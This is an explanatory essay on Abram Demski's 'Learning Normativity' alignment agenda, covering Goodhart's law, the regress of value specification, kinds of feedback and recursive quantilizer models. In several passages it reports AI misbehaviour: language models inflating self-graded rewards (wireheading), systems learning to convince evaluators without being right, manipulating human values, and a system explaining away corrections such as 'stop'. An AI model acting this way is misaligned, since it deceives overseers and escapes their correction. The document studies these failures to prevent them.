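# Abram Demski's Learning Normativity agenda

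## Learning correct behavior when no signal can be fully trusted

Learning Normativity is a research agenda in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns how a machine could learn what people mean by "should" when every label, rule, demonstration and reward it receives might be mistaken. Abram Demski proposed it in November 2020 in the Alignment Forum post *Learning Normativity*. Demski, a research scientist at AFFINE according to his MATS profile, works on agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and when one agent can trust another.

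### Proxies and how they fail

Training a machine usually means minimizing a loss function, a score that nearly always stands in for something its designers could not write down. Nobody has a formula for "drive safely and comfortably", so an engineer might instead score a car on how well it predicts the paths of human drivers. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) shows how this score can favor a far more dangerous driver. On a wide road people drift a little left or right, and a model's loss rises slightly whenever its predictions don't match that variation. Rare hazards barely affect the average, so a model that is slightly better on wide roads and much worse at hazards can have the lower loss. In a few cases, such as proving a precisely stated theorem, a score can measure exactly what people want, because a sound proof checker can verify the result.

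Goodhart's law is the general version of this worry. A measure that stands in for a goal tends to stop tracking it under strong optimization. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, distinguish several ways this happens. Height correlates imperfectly with basketball ability, so a team picked on height alone will be less skilled than a perfect correlation would predict. Carrying an umbrella does not cause rain, even though the two are correlated. Some correlations hold in ordinary cases and break only at extremes that a weak optimizer never reaches, so the proxy can look fine until it fails. Sometimes another agent deliberately games the measure.

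Wireheading is a particularly direct failure. If programmers press a button whenever a machine does something they like, and the machine maximizes button presses, then taking control of the button beats doing the work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) built a small version of this by letting language models grade their own answers and using the grade as the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The experiment gave the models control of their reward, so it doesn't show how readily a model would find such control unaided.

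Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is whether the objective is the right one, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues that objective or something that merely coincided with it during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an example of each problem. The objective was wrong in one experiment, where human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right without making them right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. *AI Deception* (2025) compares the inner failure to a student who has come to want the A+ for its own sake and cheats on the final to get it. Demski presents the core of his agenda as an approach to outer alignment, and calls inner alignment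 a separate and perhaps more pressing issue.

### What Demski means by normativity

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behavior, roughly in the sense of the word "should". He defines it largely by contrasting it with what alignment researchers had already proposed that machines learn.

In value learning, designers build a system that infers human values from evidence instead of writing the goal down themselves. Much of this work assumes that a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, a view that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes as preference matching. Demski doubts that norms have this form. They come out of a complex negotiation among people and may not maximize any set of values. For example, few people cared about the right-hand side of the road before there was a rule about it. *Alignment is social*,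 a talk abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar claim that human societies align people by collectively judging which behaviors are acceptable, and don't need to give everyone the same preferences.

Human behavior is another candidate. It carries a great deal of information about what people should do, but people also do things they would not defend, like rolling through a stop sign, and a perfect imitator would copy those too.

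That leaves approval. People can often say "good" or "bad" about an action even when they could not have produced a better one, and Demski wants a machine to use such verdicts. But he objects to treating them as a gold standard, a signal that researchers consider accurate enough to count as the truth for their purposes. When approval has that status, systems can learn to convince their evaluators, as some have.

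### Correct English

Demski's main example is language learning. English has, to some degree, correct and incorrect usage, and almost everyone learns the difference. Learners have three sources of information, none of which fully defines what they end up knowing.

Usage is the richest signal a child has for learning a language. But people make slips and typos, so the child has to sort the mistakes from the language, in effect discarding some of the data as probably wrong. Labels help with this, because a competent speaker can usually, though not infallibly, tell whether a sentence is correct. Most children are fluent before anyone teaches them a rule of grammar. The rules people can state hold in most cases but never seem to cover all of them, so linguists are still working out the grammar of languages that children speak fluently.

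Demski observes that people recognize correct usage better than they produce it, so a speaker who says something wrong can often fix it without help. He thinks this ability gives learners a way to begin surpassing their teachers. He also thinks people could recognize superhuman writing by its flawless spelling, clearer arguments, and wider and more accurate knowledge.

Demski's 2020 remark that a GPT system, trained only to imitate, should never exceed human performance is now dated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model on game transcripts that sometimes outplays everyone in them. Developers now also reward models for correct outcomes, with some of their most impressive results in mathematics. The way imitation can surpass its sources is also relevant to the language example. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated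 experts who each knew as little as a fifth of a set of invented facts and got the rest wrong at random. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors varied while their correct answers agreed. Typos vary in much the same way. When many experts shared the same mistakes, the model did well only if those who knew a subject also wrote more about it. Usage alone can therefore teach more of the norm than Demski's contrast with imitation suggests, but how much depends on how the errors are distributed, which a learner cannot simply determine from the usage.

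Jérémy, Shimi and Collman (2021), in *Review of "Learning Normativity"*, a trial of peer review for forum posts, criticize the example on different grounds. They argue that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers differ in how they treat facts, genres of fiction differ in how much disbelief a reader will suspend, and what makes prose gripping is not an extension of the rules of grammar. They also see attempts to lay down rules of usage as prescription, usually with a social or political aim, and irrelevant to how people acquire a language. This criticism is close to linguists' standard complaint about prescriptivism, which Barber and Stainton (2021), in *Linguistic Prescriptivism*, present sympathetically, without pressing it themselves, as bad evidence plus a nefarious purpose.

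I think most of Demski's argument holds if "correct" means correct in a context. A typo is a mistake in both a newspaper and a novel. Within each setting, a learner still has to deal with usage that contains errors, fallible judges and incomplete rules, and the reviewers themselves accept that language is a learnable skill with no gold standard. Variation between settings adds to the difficulty Demski cares about, since "that's wrong" may mean different things coming from a news editor and a poet. The idea of a single scale of superhuman performance is harder to defend. There may be a best speller, but there is no one ideal of exciting prose for a machine to approach. Jérémy would rather call a system superhuman when it outranks people at many tasks, each with its own norms.

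The example of language also doesn't settle whether what is "correct" is what someone "should" do. Reiland, in *Linguistic Mistakes*, reports that most philosophers in the debate over meaning agree that some uses of words are correct and others incorrect, but disagree over whether this implies anything about what a speaker may or must do. Language may therefore show how a machine could learn a standard of correctness without showing that it had learned what people ought to do.

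A commenter on the original post suspected that rules fail mostly because languages change, and that a static French would suit the Académie française. Demski replied that the problem would remain even if English stopped changing today, because statistics would not capture the rules perfectly and people could state only some of them, sometimes wrongly. He partly agreed, adding that thinking about how a language should work changes how people use it, and that speakers would probably want their language to stay adaptable.

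### The regress of specification

If no feedback is fully reliable, no loss function built from it is fully reliable either. Demski reaches the same conclusion by tracing a designer's repeated attempts to avoid the problem.

The designer begins by writing the values down, which lets everyone see what the machine is optimizing. But nobody knows what to write, and Demski expects anything people could write to fail because of Goodhart's law.

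So the designer has the machine learn the values, which means nobody needs to know them in advance. This also prevents one kind of wireheading, as Demski and Garrabrant explain using a design by Daniel Dewey. A reward maximizer predicts what its reward box will output, so it rates seizing the box highly. Dewey's agent instead evaluates each plan's predicted outcome by its current estimate of what is valuable, and that estimate gives no special value to a world with a hacked box. In an earlier post, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls this kind of wireheading the "easy problem of wireheading".

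How the machine should learn remains unspecified. It needs some way to identify humans and infer their values, and even if it does this correctly, it might find that the easiest way to satisfy those values is to change them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that gave everyone this drug would make human values very easy to satisfy.

Even if manipulation were impossible, a machine could not work out what people want from their behavior alone, a problem Demski credits to Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher. Behavior depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it. Someone on a diet who eats cake may want the cake and be acting sensibly, or want to lose weight and be acting badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that choosing the simplest explanation does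 not by itself solve the problem, because some absurd ways of dividing behavior into wants and planning are about as simple as any explanation can be. The paper argues that the divisions people would endorse are more complex. To choose among the divisions, the machine needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like.

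The next step is to learn how to learn values. According to Demski, Armstrong suggests giving the machine the right prior information, where a prior is what a learner believes before it sees the data. The machine can then correct a bad assumption about how people err. Demski says that learning the prior from people gets "99% of the way there", but people do not fully endorse their own reactions, and learning the prior requires its own loss function. One can go on to learning to learn to learn, but each step requires a new specification as well as bringing a gain.

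The regress implies that something always stays unspecified, but not that what is left over is dangerous. Demski sets aside whether 99% would be good enough for safety. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later defense of the agenda, he argues only that wireheading, manipulation and Armstrong's result make it plausible that the original problem returns one level up, where an imperfect loss function can still do great harm.

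Demski proposes having one learner work on all the levels together instead of searching for a level at which specification becomes easy. There are infinitely many levels and people can comment on only a few, so the learner can't treat each level separately and has to carry lessons over from one to another. For instance, a preference for simple hypotheses is a decent starting rule at almost any level above the lowest.

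Jérémy doubts that this ends the regress. Even if one insight, such as Occam's razor, applies everywhere, something still has to provide feedback on how the machine applies it. The plan also assumes that the useful information across all the levels is finite, so that higher levels do not keep adding more important lessons. The reviewers add that an agenda may leave such problems open. That is fair, but an infinite hierarchy is learnable only if lessons carry over between levels, and so far this is a hope illustrated by an example.

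### Two senses of "human values"

A few days later, Demski turned from machine learning to the philosophy behind it in *Normativity* (2020). One reply to the regress is that it must stop somewhere, because people are physical and their values are in their brains. Demski agrees in what he calls the descriptive sense, where a person's values are what the person would do in various situations, or some fact about the brain's reward systems, and "human logic" is whatever arguments people in fact accept.

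The normative sense has no such foundation. What someone should do depends on their goals, their beliefs, including those about their goals, and how they ought to turn all this into a decision, which they may also be uncertain about. One can reasonably ask how to use any supposedly complete list of inputs. On this view there is no ground truth for human values, only a process that can revise any particular thing, including what makes a revision legitimate. Demski worries that value learning often aims at the descriptive sense and settles on one proxy, such as what people say they value or what their choices reveal.

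One proposal defines a person's values as whatever they would conclude after thinking for a very long time. An objection is that people who think for that long might go mad or start caring about other things. Demski would give the machine the proposal, the objection, and feedback on how to reason about such objections, rather than rejecting the proposal or adopting it as the definition. He would do the same with other proposals. Adam Shimi, one of the later reviewers, asked whether this amounts to stopping at some high level. Demski answered that when to stop depends on how much the machine has learned rather than on reaching a particular level. People can stop teaching it once its uncertainty about human values is close enough to their own.

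### Whether something must stay fixed

Demski resists foundationalism, which sets down basic assumptions and reasons from them. For beliefs, these might be the axioms of probability, a prior that favors short descriptions, and Bayes' rule for updating on evidence. Demski thinks all of these now look more like good rules of thumb. He could have moved the foundation up a level, to logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can learn to assign probabilities. Instead, he asks whether a theory of rationality could do without a final level. He calls his view quasi-anti-foundationalist because he doesn't object to finding a foundation, but wants a formal theory that works while people are still unsure what the foundation is.

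One objection is that a framework covering all the finite levels would just be one more level on top. Demski answers by comparing two kinds of infinity. The ordinal ω is the first position after all the finite ones, and ω + 1 comes after it, so an overseer at ω would need another at ω + 1, and so on. The cardinal ℵ₀ is the number of whole numbers, and adding one more item does not change it (ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀). Demski wants a level of the second kind, one that also oversees itself, so that no further level exists above it where problems could start. The comparison clarifies his goal but is not evidence that such a learner can exist, because ω and ω + 1 contain equally many positions, and measuring them by size does not give the top position an overseer.

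Bunthut, a commenter on the post, argued that any formal system for working out such a self-consistent arrangement has assumptions of its own that it cannot revise. A system that could revise anything would have only physical limits, so it is hard to see how standards of rationality would constrain it. Demski replied that a programmable computer also has a rigid structure, but that this structure barely determines which programs it will run, which makes it different from an arbitrary blob of matter. He placed his goal between the computer and Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. Solomonoff induction can learn almost any pattern but can never learn that Bayes' rule was the wrong way to judge hypotheses. Demski's learner could have a fixed underlying mechanism and still learn any particular way of selecting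 hypotheses.

This concedes the literal point that something stays fixed. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski likewise writes that "we can't avoid all assumptions", but argues that a loss function is an unusually strong one. Its designers mean that good things lie roughly in some direction, but the machine is told precisely what is good. That seems right to me as a complaint about loss functions, but it only partly answers Bunthut. A computer's hardware assumes little about the program running on it, so it gives no assurance that the program is any good. Demski needs a mechanism that leaves the important questions open but still favors good answers to them, and the analogy does not supply one.

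Another commenter, romeostevensit, thought Demski had chosen the wrong option in an old trilemma, in which every justification ends in a bare assumption, continues forever or goes in a circle. Romeostevensit preferred the circle because human brains are finite. On this view, people are like the sailors on Neurath's ship, who must rebuild it at sea. They hold some of their beliefs, values and goals steady while they modify others, but none is permanently fixed.

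Demski answered, "Why not both?" He accepts circles, which he counts as a simple kind of infinite regress. But he objects that worked-out theories of this type define what it is for beliefs to cohere, for example as obeying the laws of probability, and then hold that definition fixed. He also changed his claim to say that the regress is one of uncertainty more than of justification, since people are unsure at every level and have to manage it somehow. The ship is compatible with this view, and can be described as a hierarchy in which each level specifies how the level below gets repaired. The hierarchy is useful for improving the repairs. Someone who has only the ship can run the repairs faster, but might get a worse ship sooner, while someone who can examine how the repairs work has a chance to tell good changes from bad ones. On the point that brains are finite, Demski replied that a Turing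 machine also has a finite core and can still do surprising things when given more tape.

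## What the learner must be able to do

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski lists nine requirements for learning without a trusted signal. Three concern the feedback people give, three concern the levels at which a system learns, and three concern the system's own reasoning.

| Requirement | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Learn even though any piece of data might be wrong |
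| Uncertain feedback | Accept feedback that people are unsure of |
| Reinterpretable feedback | Revise its view of what past feedback meant |
| No perfect loss function | Learn although people cannot write a score, at any level, that they would be happy to see optimized |
| Learning at all levels | Learn what to do, how to judge that, how to learn such judgements, and so on |
| Between-level sharing | Apply lessons from one level to the others |
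| Process-level feedback | Accept feedback on how it reached an answer |
| Whole-process feedback | Accept such feedback about every part of itself that adapts |
| Learned generalization of process feedback | Work out from examples which kinds of reasoning are good or bad |

### Feedback people are unsure of

A teacher who gives an ordinary label asserts that an image shows a cat or that an action was bad. Demski considers two ways for a teacher to assert less.

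A Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, sets the probability of a claim to a number the teacher chooses. Suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that some action was bad, and a teacher who is fairly sure it was bad enters 0.9. The learner's probability for the claim becomes 0.9, whatever it was before. The probability of any other claim B becomes the weighted average 0.9 × P(B | bad) + 0.1 × P(B | not bad), where P(B | bad) is how likely B would be if the action was bad.

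The other method is virtual evidence, which Demski credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and calls equivalent but more practical. The teacher states only how strong the evidence is. A strength of 9 to 1 means that the teacher's impression is nine times as likely if the action was bad as if it wasn't, so the learner multiplies its odds that the action was bad by nine. If the learner started with a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, the new odds are 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69.

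Virtual evidence of the right strength gives the same result as the Jeffrey update. Getting from 0.2 to 0.9 takes a strength of 36 to 1, so the teacher who entered 0.9 made a much stronger claim than 9 to 1, perhaps without meaning to. If the learner had already been at 0.95, the same entry would have lowered its confidence, even though the teacher was trying to support the claim. Demski objects that Jeffrey updates require someone to be confident that the chosen probabilities are correct, and he expects this to be a big problem in practice. With virtual evidence, the teacher needs to know only which way the evidence points and how strongly.

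Both methods let later evidence overturn what a teacher said, but neither lets the learner revise how much weight it gave the feedback. One of Demski's examples is a teacher whose feedback gets worse right before lunch. Suppose the teacher entered those verdicts at a strength of 9 to 1, but they deserve only 1.5 to 1, which would have moved the learner from 0.2 to about 0.27. The learner can't go back and discount the whole batch, so it has to outweigh each verdict separately with new evidence about that action.

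The learner may also be wrong about what the teacher meant. People who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual and sometimes mean that it is bad, and people who say they don't understand often mean that they don't endorse. Assigning a more careful probability to a claim doesn't help if the teacher meant a different claim. Categories can change too. A system might drop the distinction between "fruit" and "vegetable" as not useful, and Demski wants it to keep what it learned from labels that used those words. His general solution is for the system to learn a mapping from people's feedback to what they mean. But then the meaning of the training data changes as the system learns, which seems to leave no fixed loss function to train it on.

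Weeks later, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski added two clarifications. Robust listening means that people can always correct a system that goes wrong. Arbitrary reinterpretation means that the system can completely revise how it interprets feedback, using a rich model of what people mean. The two are in tension because a system with that much freedom could explain away any correction, for instance by concluding that people who tell it to stop don't really want it to. Demski designed his second formal model partly to reconcile them.

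### A prior about communication

In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed starting with what feedback means. The system assumes that someone chose a message in order to communicate, and infers why they chose it over the alternatives. He illustrates this with Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words. "Blue" could be a clue for "sky" and "sapphire" or for "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather", so the clue is probably for "sky" and "sapphire".

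The calculation proceeds in rounds. Suppose the only pairs are "sky" and "water" and "sky" and "sapphire", and the only clues are "blue" and "weather". "Blue" fits both pairs equally well, while "weather" fits only "sky" and "water". Taken literally, "blue" gives each pair a probability of 0.5. In the next round, the listener assumes that the speaker picked whichever clue makes the intended pair most probable on the literal reading. For "sky" and "water" that clue is "weather", so a listener who hears "blue" now assigns probability 1 to "sky" and "sapphire". Further rounds change nothing, so the listener has reached a fixed point, which stands in for the endless chain of what the speaker thinks the listener thinks the speaker thinks. Wentworth saw this as a different solution to the problem Demski was describing.

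Real people are not perfect speakers, so for alignment Wentworth substitutes a rough model of how people choose their words. The messages could include training data and even the system's own source code, since programmers chose that code expecting it to work. A system that treated its code this way might recognize a bug as a mistake and do what the programmers had intended. If the code and the model of people started out close enough, the system would converge on what people meant. Wentworth writes that the idea "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment", but that it offers some tolerance for error in the pieces.

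Demski replied, in the comments on *Learning Normativity*, that this was the wrong place to start because it hard-codes one model of communication, which the system can never get beyond. Wentworth's own mathematics gives this objection some support, because many ways of matching messages to meanings satisfy the fixed-point condition, and the one the listener reaches depends on where the rounds begin. Demski granted that treating source code as a message might let a system revise its model of communication, but thought this would be very difficult. He also admitted that his own first model included nothing like Wentworth's idea. He preferred to work out how a system could learn at all levels, and then teach it about communication as part of a broader education.

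Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how an AI would move beyond its initial model. But Demski's order of work has a similar gap, because a system can only interpret its first lessons about communication using whatever model of communication it already has.

### Sharing lessons between levels

The requirements about levels address the regress of specification. Demski thinks people have something useful to say at each level, even if only an approximate score or a few examples, so he doesn't want any level to stay fixed.

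In the comments on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski counts advice on how to think about uncertain values as third-level feedback, one level above information about the value function. The system only has to be able to accept each type of feedback, and doesn't have to sort its own thoughts by level.

Without sharing between levels, the levels that people never comment on would stay highly uncertain, and Demski argues that this uncertainty would spread to the levels below. A system with little idea how to learn values can't learn much from evidence about them, however much people provide. He expects lessons about how to recognize a malign hypothesis to hold at every level. A malign hypothesis is a candidate model inside the learner that predicts well but pursues aims of its own.

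### Feedback on reasoning

People can sometimes see that a method is bad without being able to find a bad answer. Demski claims that feedback on answers alone cannot eliminate wireheading or manipulation. When a commenter asked whether this was an established result, Demski had no citation but gave an argument.

When a system learns a model of where its reward comes from, the model that fits the data best is that the reward comes from the reward button, because physically it does, even when someone presses the button by mistake. The designers want the system to learn that the reward comes from people's values, but that model may predict the presses less accurately, so more presses can strengthen the wrong model. Manipulation creates a similar problem. The theory that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates will fit all the feedback, including feedback the system has manipulated.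 With process-level feedback, people could penalize these models directly.

For a Bayesian learner, this is feedback on hypotheses, and in theory it is easy to provide. A person can simply rule out a hypothesis, as contradicting data would. But the learner gets little from this feedback. Suppose the learner has four hypotheses, A1 and A2 on one branch and B1 and B2 on another. In Solomonoff induction, a branch would be a set of programs that begin with the same code, which can affect everything after it, even by switching to a different programming language. An inspector finds that A1 is malign and deletes it. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.7, so the learner divides each by 0.7.

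| Hypothesis | Before | After deleting A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Branch A is less probable overall only because it lost A1. A2 has become more probable, even though it shares code with A1, which turned out to be malign. A2 is still half as probable as B1, as it was before the deletion. If the learner only deleted hypotheses and rescaled the rest, people would have to find every malign hypothesis themselves. A learner that treated A1's fault as grounds for suspecting A2, and halved A2's weight before rescaling, would have put A2 at about 0.17.

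Something in the learner has to make that judgement about A2. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski asks for whole-process feedback, with hypotheses that judge each other and themselves, because he sees a problem with adding a separate overseer. The overseer would be a second set of hypotheses that learn from people's verdicts to predict which of the first set are malign. People would have no way to give process-level feedback on the second set, whose hypotheses are malign just as often unless someone can show otherwise. A third set to watch the second would have the same problem.

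It is unclear how to calculate with such hypotheses. The probability the learner assigns to a hypothesis could depend on that same probability. A new observation would shift the probabilities in the usual way, and then they would shift again, because hypotheses that had just become less probable would do less to raise or lower the probabilities of others. Demski suspects that this has to violate Bayes' rule.

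A commenter guessed that a couple of people could solve the problem part-time in a few years, and suggested that one component might read a log of the system's thoughts, judge them and modify the system, including itself, in response. Demski agreed that meeting this requirement alone might not take years. He worried more about meeting all the requirements together, since each might have an easy answer but those answers might not work together.

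### Why Demski wants all nine

Demski wrote *Four Motivations* because he was satisfied with his list but not with his explanation of why it mattered. The post gives four arguments for the list, each with a different starting point.

One argument starts with outer alignment, where the regress of specification leads to the requirements about levels and imperfect feedback. Even with a system that meets those requirements, people will need process-level feedback, because they will want to tell it some things that are hard to express as good or bad outcomes.

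The learner must also be able to cope with human error. Teachers give wrong labels, designers choose wrong loss functions, and engineers build the wrong architecture. Whole-process feedback would keep the engineers' mistakes from becoming permanent, and learned generalization would let the system anticipate corrections.

The remaining two are more theoretical. If the aim is to warn a system away from malign hypotheses, the deletion example shows why the system must generalize, and the overseer example shows why feedback must reach the whole process. Demski also wants to extend learning theory. Solomonoff induction comes with regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner can do than the best hypothesis it considers. These bounds cover predictions of observations, but none exist for feedback about hypotheses. Demski wants them for as many kinds of feedback as possible.

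The four arguments don't support every requirement equally. Demski says that imperfect feedback and imperfect loss functions matter less when the aim is a theory of process-level feedback. Someone who cares mainly about malign hypotheses could reasonably work from a shorter list of requirements, which would avoid some of the difficulty of combining them all.

### Obstacles outside the list

Demski names three obstacles to inner alignment that would remain even if someone worked out how to make a system learn from this kind of feedback. One is that people can't judge reasoning they can't read, so they need powerful transparency tools. Another is that if people can label only very simple examples, the system must generalize from those to cases no person understands. Demski describes his project as designing the system one would want if one had "magical transparency tools". Real tools are improving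 but incomplete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms toward nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models' internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate that activity into readable text, although their training method does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

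The system also needs a benign starting point. Because the system helps decide what feedback means, a malign one could interpret corrections in its own favor. Demski hopes for a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which repeated self-correction leads to a good result, but the system has to begin inside it.

The last obstacle is that hypotheses are untrusted code, and a straightforward learner has to run a hypothesis to evaluate it. Giving a malign hypothesis a tiny probability does not protect the learner if the hypothesis exploits a vulnerability while running.

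### Whether the requirements ask too much

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels. When they think abstractly about how to judge judgements, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

Demski agreed, in the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, that this was a significant barrier. But he wanted a system that could handle feedback at any level, and it wouldn't need feedback at every level because it would generalize. Shah asked whether five levels would be enough if people couldn't comment on a sixth. Demski supposed that the cause was limited working memory. A system that extrapolated naively would copy people's confusion at the sixth level. He would want it to reason as if it had the feedback people would give with more working memory, to the extent that they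 endorse such people as better reasoners. That is the goal, but whether the system could reach it still depends on how well lessons carry over from the lower levels.

Shah also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, and that a system with a decent notion of being helpful, or of accepting correction, would probably be fine. He suspected that Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which people are more likely to choose better options, works mainly because it makes feedback uncertain. Demski replied that the model implies the most probable choice is the best one, so it gives the wrong answer whenever mistakes are more common than correct choices.

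Shah accepted this and said designers should update the model as systems become more capable. He saw no need for a method that works at every level of capability, as long as designers can notice when their method fails and fix it before going further. Demski thought this only delayed the move to learning at all levels, because designers would eventually want to automate the fixes. Demski was less firm about whether the requirements are necessary. He called them an important goalpost, but necessary only if nobody solves the problem at some finite level.

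Shah also made a point that seems harder to answer, which is that a training method based on a crude interpretation of feedback can still produce a system that interprets feedback well. Training on simple comparisons might give a language model that understands what people mean by their instructions, and it could apply that understanding at every level, much as human brains reuse the same heuristics. Shah came to agree that a system should reason at all levels, but he still did not see why this would take a special training scheme. He and Demski also continued to disagree about how much warning designers would get. Demski doubted that designers could be sure how capable a system was, and therefore whether their safety tools were still adequate. Shah thought good tools might keep working as computing power and data grew by many orders of magnitude.

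## Two formal models built from recursive quantilizers

Demski worried that his nine requirements would look impossible to meet, so he ended *Learning Normativity* with a model as a proof of concept. In December 2020 he published a second one that fixed some of the first model's failures. By then he had begun to doubt quantilizers, the component both models use.

### How a quantilizer limits risk

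A quantilizer is a mild optimizer that uses a value function, which ranks the options, and a safe distribution, which people trust to contain few catastrophic options. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the safe distribution. If q is 1, it samples from the whole safe distribution and the value function has no effect. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like an ordinary maximizer.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a safe distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. A maximizer with a badly specified goal of reducing cancer might do so by making another terminal illness more common. People would rarely do that, so a quantilizer using this distribution is unlikely to do it either.

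Suppose a share c of the safe distribution is catastrophic. In the worst case, the value function ranks every catastrophic option within the top fraction q, from which the quantilizer samples. These options make up c/q of that fraction, so the risk of picking one is at most c/q. If one option in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer samples from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds however bad the value function is, which is why Demski thought quantilizers would help when nobody has a perfect loss function.

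The guarantee depends entirely on the safe distribution. Demski and Garrabrant had already asked where people would get such a distribution and how they would estimate its errors. They also cautioned that stronger optimization would seem to keep improving performance until the system failed, possibly without warning. A quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

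### The recursive idea

In an earlier post, *Stable Pointers to Value III*, Demski considered having the machine learn the safe distribution. The machine would have to search for distributions that fit people's feedback, and a strong search would reintroduce the problem of Goodhart's law. So the machine should quantilize that search too, which requires a safe distribution over safe distributions, and so on.

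Demski called this "a fairly hopeless idea", but he wanted to see where it led. He hoped that a single safe distribution could serve every level by capturing something like people's sense of which methods are not fishy. Early on, the machine would barely optimize and would mostly ask people questions. He worried mainly that people would struggle to answer them. People can judge a plan, but they would have to study samples and inspect code to judge a distribution over distributions of plans, and he thought this would take a massive advance in transparency tools.

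### The UTAA model

Demski's November 2020 model uses the same kind of object at every level, called a UTAA ("unified type for all arguments"). It holds a value function V, a safe distribution S, a fraction q and an output o, such as a plan or some text. In practice, a UTAA would have to be a program or neural network that can produce all four, because V and S are too big to store as tables.

The quantilizer makes a new UTAA from three others. It takes a distribution over UTAAs (S) from one, a ranking of UTAAs (V) from another and q from the third. Each of those three is made the same way from three more, so the process forms a tree. A tree with n levels needs 3ⁿ starting UTAAs, which is 59,049 for ten levels. The user reads the output o from the final UTAA.

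Demski wants a tree so deep that adding another level would make no difference. The final UTAAs then follow a stationary distribution, which means that if the quantilizer draws its three inputs from this distribution, its outputs follow the same distribution. This lets Demski replace infinitely many levels with one learner.

A stationary distribution is not necessarily good. Suppose a UTAA's safe distribution contains only that UTAA. Quantilizing with three copies of it returns the same UTAA, so a distribution containing nothing else is stationary, whatever that UTAA values. Demski would influence which stationary distribution results by choosing the initial distribution, which supplies the starting UTAAs.

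Mixing two initial distributions can produce results that neither produces alone. In a Markov chain, where each state depends only on the previous one, a mixture of two starting points leads to the same mixture of their results. This doesn't hold for a tree, because a tree combines several independent draws. Demski compares it to flipping a biased coin twice and applying XOR, which gives 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. If the coin lands on 1 with probability p, XOR gives 1 with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 0 for a coin that always lands on 0 or always lands on 1, but 0.5 for a fair coin, which is an equal mixture of the two. Similarly, two kinds of starting UTAA might each be harmless alone but produce something harmful together. The system therefore needs probabilities for whole initial distributions, not just for individual starting UTAAs.

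When people object to a UTAA, the system lowers the probability of the initial distributions that produce it. Suppose, for example, that two initial distributions, A and B, are equally probable, and a bad UTAA comes out of 30% of A's runs and 10% of B's. One simple rule multiplies each distribution's probability by its chance of not producing the bad UTAA, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A's probability would then be about 0.44 and B's about 0.56.

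People could give this system feedback at any level. If they label an output as bad, the system updates against every UTAA containing that output. If they supply records of human behavior, the system can check how well each UTAA's safe distribution fits the records. They can also comment on how one UTAA's value function scores another's safe distribution, or teach value functions to look for suspicious code. But the only way Demski knew to calculate the updates was to build a large tree and run it many times for each initial distribution.

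### How the UTAA model scored

Demski scored the model against his own requirements.

| Requirement | Demski's assessment |
|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Not directly addressed |
| Uncertain feedback | No method given, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | A big failing |
| No perfect loss function | Very significantly addressed |
| Learning at all levels | Very significantly addressed |
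| Between-level sharing | Significantly addressed |
| Process-level feedback | Significantly addressed |
| Whole-process feedback | Somewhat addressed |
| Learned generalization of process feedback | Significantly addressed |

He considered the lack of reinterpretable feedback the most serious problem. The model uses a fixed rule to translate each piece of feedback into an update on UTAAs. The UTAAs might learn that the verdicts a teacher gives before lunch are unreliable, but the system would still give those verdicts the same weight.

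The other main failure could occur if most of the starting UTAAs, at the top of the tree, are malign. They could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and those successors could pass the bugs on. The malign UTAAs would then be absent from the stationary distribution, so feedback against them there would have no effect. People could object to them in the initial distribution instead, but the system would not generalize from this feedback, because nothing selected the starting UTAAs, so there is no selection behavior to correct.

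The only solution Demski saw was to assume that the initial distribution is already stationary. Any malign UTAAs present at the start would then also appear later, and feedback would count against whatever selects them. But he did not know how to find a stationary distribution without running the process, which might involve running malign code.

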